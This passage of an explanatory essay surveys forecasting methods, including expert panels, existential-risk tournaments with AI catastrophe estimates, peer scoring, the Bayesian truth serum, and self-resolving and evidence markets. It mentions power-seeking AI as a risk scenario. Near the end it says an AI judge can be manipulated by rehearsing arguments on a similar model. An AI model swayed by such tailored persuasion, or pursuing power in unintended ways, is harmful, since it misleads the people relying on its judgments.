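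An AI forecaster that gives weight to a thin market's price may pass some of the market's errors on to people who never look at the market. In the earlier example, someone could raise the market's probability of an epidemic from 2% to 7% for about $13, and part of that increase would carry over into the AI's forecast. ForecastBench runs its baseline models both with and without the market price, and a company that sells AI forecasts could do the same for its customers. A large difference between the two forecasts would be a reason to check who has been trading.

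## Expert panels

An expert panel is a group of specialists who estimate something under rules that keep the most senior or most talkative member from deciding the answer. Governments and companies use panels for quantities that nobody can measure yet, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt. Panel members can also explain their answers.

Explanations matter to people who have to defend a decision. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in an interview that policymakers can hardly rely on a "black box number" from a group of people recruited online, and that they find it much easier to rely on analysts who can describe the mechanisms behind a risk (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

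Experts can also split a vague question into parts. Rose Hadshar, in an article written with the Institute, cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the danger from AI by 2070. He put these chances on four steps, each assuming the ones before it:

- 65% that people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at a reasonable cost
- 80% that they will have strong incentives to do so
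- 40% that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use
- 65% that some systems in use will seek power and do enormous damage, for example over $1 trillion

Multiplying these gives about 14%. Someone who finds that too high can identify the step they disagree with. If they put the third step at 10%, for instance, the result falls to 3.4%. Splitting a question can also introduce errors. If the correct probability for each of five steps is 95% but a cautious expert says 80% every time, the product is 33% instead of 77%.

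In a 17-month case study on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute tried out "conditional trees", a method in which experts help generate the smaller questions.

A panel can also estimate the risk of human extinction, which no ordinary contract can price, but it is hard to know whether to believe the estimate.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It works like this:

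1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and they answer separately.
2. The facilitator sends back the median and the spread of the answers, along with the experts' reasons but not their names.
3. The experts revise their answers or explain why they are keeping them.
4. The facilitator repeats this until the answers settle down, and usually reports the final median.

In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after five rounds they were much closer together. That convergence doesn't show that the answers became more accurate. Anonymity stops a junior engineer from deferring to a famous one, but people may still move toward the median just because it is the median.

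Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equally accurate in two.

The IDEA protocol, which Australian researchers developed, lets experts talk to each other. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the question alone, then gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range.
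2. The group sees everyone's answers without names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the evidence and of what the question means.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate, with no pressure to agree.
4. The facilitator averages the second estimates.

Before averaging the experts' ranges, the facilitator adjusts them to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is 100, and the expert is 60% confident that the true value is between 80 and 140. To turn this into an 80% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of about 73 to 153.

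Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 14 future events at the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individual answers, and discussion improved both, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording.

Both methods usually count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The organizer knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, experts give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

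The first part of the score is statistical accuracy. If sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i and pᵢ is the share that should have, the mismatch is

d = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

The accuracy score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For N questions, it is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2Nd.

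The second part, information, rewards narrow ranges. If an expert's 90% range sits in the middle of all the plausible values and covers a fraction w of them, with the expert's median at its center, the information score is

0.9 ln(0.9 / w) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / (1 − w)).

An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information. Here are three invented experts who answered ten test questions:

| Expert | True answers in each of the four intervals | Accuracy | Share of plausible values covered | Information | Weight |
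|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 50% | 0.37 | 50.3% |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 25% | 0.95 | 49.2% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 10% | 1.76 | 0.5% |

C's 90% ranges were very narrow, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, so C gets almost no weight. A and B get about equal weight because B's narrower ranges make up for lower accuracy. If A, B and C put the chance that a flood will overtop a certain dam at 30%, 10% and 1%, the weighted average is 20%, while the plain average is 14%.

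With ten questions, the weights depend a lot on luck. If one of the two values below B's range had fallen inside it, B's accuracy would have matched A's and B's weight would have risen to 72%.

### How accurate experts have been

In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that used the classical model. Weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 32 of them, but this was an easy test because it used the same questions to set the weights and to grade the result. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and graded the forecasts on the rest, performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies. In 2008, Robert Clemen had run a stricter test on 14 earlier studies. Performance weighting won in only nine, which could easily be chance.

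The 26 wins are on the combined score. Performance weighting was somewhat less statistically accurate than equal weighting on new questions, but its answers were much more informative. It is therefore most useful to someone who needs a narrow range and can accept a slightly higher risk that the truth lies outside it.

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts gives reason to be cautious about unaided judgement. As Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He then collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades.

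Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's military spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts did about as well as someone who gave each answer a one-in-three chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. The experts beat students who had read a short briefing, but specialists did no better than experts from other fields.

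These experts worked alone, without feedback or averaging, so their record doesn't show how well a Delphi panel would have done. Specialist knowledge can also help more over long periods. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

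### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters four months to persuade each other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only specialists or only superforecasters. The organizers then merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group to debate and revise their forecasts again. Finally, participants could read another team's arguments. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

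Participants could win money for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. For forecasts about dates after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers.

These median forecasts for 2100 come from Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A catastrophe means that about a tenth of humanity or more dies within five years, and extinction includes any fall in population to below 5,000.

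| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The specialists' AI figures come from only about 30 people. Medians also hide a lot of disagreement, since some superforecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differed by several orders of magnitude.

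Participants also gave written reasons for their forecasts. Those who saw little danger from AI argued that millions of people live in very remote places, that killing them all would be extremely hard, and that humans would defend themselves. Those who saw more danger answered that AI could design biological weapons or improve itself, and might need to succeed only once.

Disagreement about whether advanced AI will arrive explains only a small part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate of extinction risk from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would arrive by 2070. Under the same assumption, specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

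Discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, when nobody would soon prove them wrong, but not for the near future.

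Some participants blamed the format, a debate in comment threads. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting their own reasoning by then. Another wanted video or voice calls. The Institute later brought together 22 people for a more intensive debate, and each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on it. The concerned group initially put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the skeptics put it at 0.1%, and again they barely changed their estimates.

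According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, one of the best short-term questions that the skeptics and the concerned group could find would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between them. They agreed much more about the next thousand years, with the skeptics giving a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity and the concerned group giving 40%. Karger thinks much of their dispute is about when AI will become dangerous, which a single probability for 2100 would not have shown.

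### What happened next

Several of the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025 were about AI. The Institute's article *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to the progress AI actually made:

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
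| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Anyone who expected slow progress in language models would have made all four mistakes, so they aren't independent.

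Specialists were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists also expected faster change than superforecasters did in AI, where this made their forecasts more accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. Combining forecasts only removes errors that differ from person to person, so it can't correct a blind spot that nearly everyone shares, as with AI.

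Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk. Weighting participants by their accuracy on these questions, as Cooke does with test questions, would therefore do little to settle the dispute between pessimists and optimists over extinction. More questions resolve in 2030 and will provide a better test, because they cover eight years instead of three.

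### A standing panel on AI

The tournament's forecasts stop at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since the summer of 2025, the Institute has surveyed a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, about once a month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company employees. For comparison, the Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

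For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated in May and June the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years. They also gave estimates for a world where AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. The experts' medians were:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | With no assumption | If AI progress is rapid |
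|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The difference between the estimates for slow and rapid progress doesn't measure what slowing AI down would achieve, for the same reason that a conditional market doesn't measure the effect of a decision. Rapid progress may be more likely in a world where companies race and governments don't interfere, and those conditions could themselves be dangerous.

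AI models gave higher estimates when the Institute asked them in September. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median of 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100 from four leading models. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models' good record on short-term questions is little help in deciding whether they or the experts are closer to the truth.

Panelists also expect large benefits. In the June and July survey, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. The experts expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow. But they expected people worldwide to be hardly any more satisfied with their lives.

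Sometimes the panel also settles the question it forecasts. The Institute defined general AI and asked whether most panelists will one day agree that AI meets the definition, because nobody could settle a question about when general AI will exist. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it happens. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so they would think general AI by then is less likely than not.

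### Who answers, and how the question is put

People who already worry about extinction may be more eager to join a tournament about it. About 42% of the specialists in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. One commenter on the Institute's announcement noted that 51% of specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and suspected that the specialists who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

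LEAP recruits more widely than the tournament did. Its experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, compared with 12% among the tournament's AI specialists, even though AI had meanwhile advanced faster than the tournament's participants expected. The questions weren't identical, but the difference suggests that estimates depend heavily on which experts are asked.

Wording can matter even more. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the Institute replied, in a personal capacity, that this probably affected the tournament less, because most specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could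 change an estimate tenfold. Asking half of a panel for percentages and the other half for odds would show how large the effect is.

Readers can also misunderstand which question a panel answered. LEAP's first report said that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the Institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events at the end of 2030. Someone certain that 23% of panelists would choose it, and that those panelists would be wrong, should also have answered 23%. After readers objected, the Institute corrected the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

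Nobody loses money or much reputation for a bad forecast about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such questions poorly, because feedback is slow and near-term proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for agreeing with the other participants. This gives them a reason to make an effort before the outcome is known, but the participants may all be wrong.

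Estimates about AI also go out of date quickly. In the spring 2026 survey, experts predicted the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person takes to do it. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, the evaluator METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model from Anthropic.

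In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis about a year later, in November 2026.

Asking the same people again at least shows how fast opinion is changing. Over nine months, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than a point.

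## Paying forecasters when no outcome will be observed

When nobody will observe the answer to a question, an organizer who wants to pay for good forecasts can compare them only with other people's forecasts and whatever evidence people can produce. Grading forecasters against other people's reports is called peer scoring.

The simplest kind of peer scoring rewards two people for giving the same answer. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored if their labels matched. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, illustrates the drawback with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognizes the species should still type "lynx", because the other player probably won't recognize it. The game therefore gives experts a reason to leave out anything that isn't common knowledge.

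Peer scoring also gives a weaker guarantee of honesty than the Brier score, under which forecasters do best by reporting their beliefs whatever anyone else does. Under peer scoring, honesty is at most an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. There are usually other equilibria, including some in which everyone gives the same meaningless answer.

People do find these other equilibria. In an online game that Xi Alice Gao and colleagues described in 2014, players under peer scoring learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, while most players told the truth without it. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes and found "sparse and generally weak" evidence that they make answers more truthful, partly because most are too complicated to explain to participants.

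### Predicting another group's median

Reciprocal scoring is designed to make the truth the natural answer to agree on. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person's payment depends on how close they come to the other group's median. If someone forecasts f and the other group's median is m, the payment could be

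A − c(f − m)²,

where the organizer chooses A and c. On average, this is highest when f is the forecaster's expectation of m. A forecaster who thinks a disaster has a 10% chance but expects the other group to say 2% should therefore report 2%.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the hope that each group will expect the others to aim for accuracy, so the most accurate answer becomes the one to agree on. Karger and colleagues show what this requires with an example of three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Any answer works if everyone expects it. But if everyone knows that one forecaster always does the modeling, and that anyone who does it will get the same figure, the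 others can win only by doing it too.

On many questions, careful people reach different estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, even with reciprocal scoring, the specialists' median probability of extinction caused by AI was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything they think only they know, such as an untranslated article. Karger and colleagues answer that large groups will usually find such information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it must also persuade enough group members to move the median. Karger and colleagues recommend keeping group membership anonymous so that friends in opposite groups can't coordinate their answers.

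Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in a large randomized experiment. In June 2021, 1,284 people from an online survey site answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. Each of three groups could win five $100 prizes, but the method of awarding them differed between groups. The table shows errors in standard deviations from the average of the group whose prizes were awarded at random, so a more negative figure means a smaller error.

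| Who won the prizes | Median error | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Those closest to the real outcomes | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Those closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| People drawn at random | −0.34 | 37 minutes |

The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat the third. On a second measure, which also graded the ranges people gave, those paid for matching the real outcomes did slightly better than those paid for matching superforecasters (p = 0.03).

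Reciprocal scoring is meant to have forecasters predict the answers of a similar group, but Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they may have trusted to be nearly right. Those superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. The experiment is good evidence that people will work to match a panel of experts who have a reason to be accurate, but it doesn't show what happens when neither group will ever be graded on an outcome.

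Karger and colleagues tried that in August 2020 with two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters. For two weeks the teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under existing policies, and how many would die if the country immediately adopted each of 13 policies or policy packages. The forecasters had to assume that nothing else changed, to avoid the selection bias of conditional markets.

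The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But both had a financial reason to agree, and their agreement didn't make their forecasts of total deaths accurate. Together they expected 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in just the first nine months of 2021. Peer scoring can't penalize an error that both teams share, and nobody can check the policy estimates directly.

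In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, typically about 15% away from their true belief.

### Answers that are more common than people expect

Pollsters face a similar problem when they ask people about their private opinions or habits, because they can't check the answers. In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring method for such questions, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what percentage of people will choose each answer. An answer's score is

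ln(share of people who chose it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. The method therefore rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The full version also pays for accurate predictions.

Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. Forty say yes, and each of them predicts that 45% of people will say yes. The other 60 say no, and each of them predicts that 25% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 32% for yes and 66% for no. "Yes" then scores ln(0.40/0.316) = 0.23 and "no" scores ln(0.60/0.662) = −0.10.

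The people who honestly answered no scored badly, but they couldn't have known in advance that they would. People tend to treat their own behavior as evidence of how others behave. Someone who has exaggerated expects 45% of people to say yes and knows that people who haven't exaggerated will predict a lower figure, so they expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. Someone who hasn't exaggerated expects 75% of people to say no and can conclude by the same reasoning that "no" will be more common than predicted. Each therefore expects to score better by answering honestly.

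The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and updates them correctly, and that the sample is so large that no single answer affects the shares. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013), co-written by the method's inventor, acknowledges that real surveys are unlikely to meet these conditions. For example, people who give the same answer often make very different predictions. The method also has equilibria in which people do not answer honestly.

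Weaver and Prelec therefore tested it on people. They showed 133 participants 72 names and terms from subjects such as philosophy and computing, and asked which ones they recognized. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognize those was lying or careless. Some participants competed for $25 payments, which went to the third of them with the best truth-serum scores. Among the others, a random third received $25. Within each group, some people also received ten cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to lie.

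Participants scored by the truth serum claimed to know fewer invented items than the control group did, but about as many real ones. This was true even of those who earned ten cents per claim. They also spent almost a minute longer on the survey.

The experimenters had told participants that the truth serum rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it, so some may have believed it could catch liars. But in a later experiment, people who received payments based on their scores without any explanation also claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that the payments themselves had an effect. The truth serum also worked better than asking people to sign an oath of honesty.

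These experiments show that the method can make people more honest about what they know, though an honest forecast can still be wrong. If a biologist sincerely believes that octopuses aren't conscious, the truth serum gives the biologist a reason to say so, but it can't show whether the belief is correct.

### Markets that settle on their own last price

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply peer scoring to a market. Traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small probability α. The last trader's forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A trader who moved the probability from q₀ to q receives

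b × [r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))].

This is the logarithmic market scoring rule with the last forecast, r, in place of a yes-or-no outcome. If the last forecast is 80%, a Yes contract pays 80 cents. With b = $1,000, a trader who raised the probability from 50% to 70% gains $167 if the last forecast is 80% and loses $172 if it is 40%.

The last few traders receive a flat fee instead, because a trader whose forecast is compared with one made soon afterwards can profit by lying. In an example from the paper, the market stands at 50%, and the first trader has private information that could justify either 49% or 99% but turns out to justify 49%. The next trader knows almost nothing and will believe whatever the first one reports. If the market closes after the second trader's forecast and pays the first trader by the formula, the first trader earns almost nothing by honestly reporting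 49%, but about $640 by reporting 99%.

The lie stops being profitable if enough people with information of their own trade afterwards, because their forecasts pull the probability back toward the truth. If k later traders are enough, the sponsor pays the last k traders the flat fee. To score an average of T other traders, the sponsor sets α to 1/(T + k). With T = 50 and k = 10, the market has a one in 60 chance of closing after each forecast. Traders don't know whether they are near the end, so they have to assume that their forecast may be scored.

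Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if traders are rational, don't mind risk, start from the same beliefs and each know something useful. The proof also assumes that, if the true answer were known, one trader's information wouldn't help predict another's. This last assumption fails if they all read the same mistaken report. The last forecast then repeats the mistake, and the sponsor pays traders as if that forecast were the truth.

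If every trader repeats the opening probability, nobody earns anything, so traders have some reason to prefer honesty. But a group that controls the market can move the probability from 50% to 99% and keep it there, which earns the group about $640 whatever the truth is. An alternative design compares each trader's forecast with the forecast made a fixed number of places later, but traders could then alternate between 0% and 100% and, in theory, earn unlimited amounts. Comparing everyone with a single final forecast at least limits the sponsor's loss.

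Manipulation is a more serious danger here than in an ordinary market, because a trader who pushes the price profits if the change lasts until the close. On Manifold, more than half of the effect of small pushes lasted for two months. The proof assumes that each person trades only once, so it excludes traders who come back to defend an earlier bet. The one-trade limit would be hard to enforce on a platform where people can open several accounts.

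The only support for self-resolving markets so far is a proof, and Srinivasan and colleagues call testing them on people the most important next step.

### Settling a bet on submitted evidence

Evidence markets settle a question using evidence, not just opinions. In the 2026 proposal by Hossain and colleagues, traders can bet, submit evidence or do both. The main example is a market on which AI model is best at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it counts in favor of every model that answers the question correctly.

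The market closes after K pieces of evidence have come in. If a share θᵢ of them supports option i, that option wins with probability

e^(θᵢ/τ) / (e^(θ₁/τ) + … + e^(θₙ/τ)),

where the organizer chooses τ. The organizer draws the winner by lottery so that nobody gains much by hiding evidence. If model A answers 70% of the test questions correctly and model B answers 50%, A wins 88% of the time when τ is 0.1. But a trader who holds 5% of the evidence may then be able to change the odds by as much as 25 percentage points by withholding it. Setting τ at 1 lowers that limit to 2.5 points, but the better model then wins only 55% of the time. Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can ignore the lottery and look at the evidence, which is what the market was meant to collect.

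The market pays for evidence by lowering b, the setting that determines how much traders can win or lose, whenever someone submits something useful. If b falls from b₀ to b₁ and the trader moves the probability of the winning option from q₀ to q₁, the trader receives

b₁ ln(q₁) − b₀ ln(q₀).

Suppose two options each stand at 50%, and a trader submits evidence that lowers b from $1,000 to $900 without changing the forecast. The trader receives 100 × ln 2, or $69, whichever option wins. If the options stood at 90% and 10%, the same evidence would earn about $33 on average, because the average payment falls as the forecast moves further from 50%.

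Hossain and colleagues prove that traders can gain only a little by misreporting their beliefs or withholding evidence, and that the sponsor's loss is limited. But they assume that traders already have their evidence and can't fake it. Someone who has bet on model A has an incentive to look only for questions that A answers well, and submitting all of those would count as full disclosure. The lottery also gives each piece of evidence equal weight, so ten weak studies of a policy's effects could outweigh one good trial.

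Someone has to reject evidence that is false, irrelevant or a duplicate. Peer scoring is unsuitable because the people checking the evidence may have bets of their own. Hossain and colleagues use an AI model instead. Anyone who thinks its decision is wrong can stake money and submit a written argument, and the model decides again. If the decision stays the same, the challenger loses the stake.

The AI judge is therefore the obvious target for manipulation. A trader with a large bet can test arguments on a similar model until one persuades it. Kota's debates between AI models showed that a confident opponent can talk a model out of the right answer. According to the proposal, the judge remains a central point of failure, but better models should make fewer errors. Like the self-resolving market, the proposal includes proofs but no experiment.

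### Checking a few claims at random

Lehmann advises against any form of peer scoring when the answer can be checked. If checking is possible but expensive, an organizer can use a random audit, collecting forecasts on many claims, testing a few claims chosen at random, and paying only for the forecasts on those.

Paying for only one claim in ten doesn't change which forecast earns the most on average, so forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, even if they expect everyone else to lie. As in the earlier example of markets on 100 experiments, the organizer has to raise the payments tenfold to keep research worthwhile, but scored forecasters, unlike traders, don't have to put up any money.

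The choice must be random. Suppose a forecaster thinks a published finding has a 60% chance of being sound, and laboratories can often tell which findings are shaky. If they test 5% of sound findings and 20% of shaky ones, a tested finding has only a 27% chance of being sound (0.03 / (0.03 + 0.08)). A forecaster who earns money only on tested findings should therefore report 27%. The same selection problem distorts conditional markets, and choosing at random removes it.

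Markets on whether scientific studies replicate give some idea of how accurate such forecasts can be. In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues reported on markets in which researchers bet on psychology experiments that other laboratories were repeating. The market price was on the right side of 50% for 71% of the 41 completed replications. Only 16 of the studies replicated, so someone who bet against every one would have been right 61% of the time. A later analysis pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings, and found that the markets were right 73% of the time. These forecasts are useful but can't replace the experiments. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, since a small study can miss a real effect.

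Those markets covered studies that laboratories had already arranged to repeat. Replication Markets, a DARPA-funded project, came closer to a random audit. It collected forecasts on about 3,000 claims from the social and behavioral sciences, and laboratories would test only a small fraction of them.

An organizer could also mix questions that can't be checked with similar ones that can, and pay only for forecasts on the checkable ones. This gives people a reason to work on every question only if they can't tell which ones might be checked. They might not know which of 100 drug trials a sponsor can afford to repeat, but they will know that they won't be paid for a correct forecast about human extinction.
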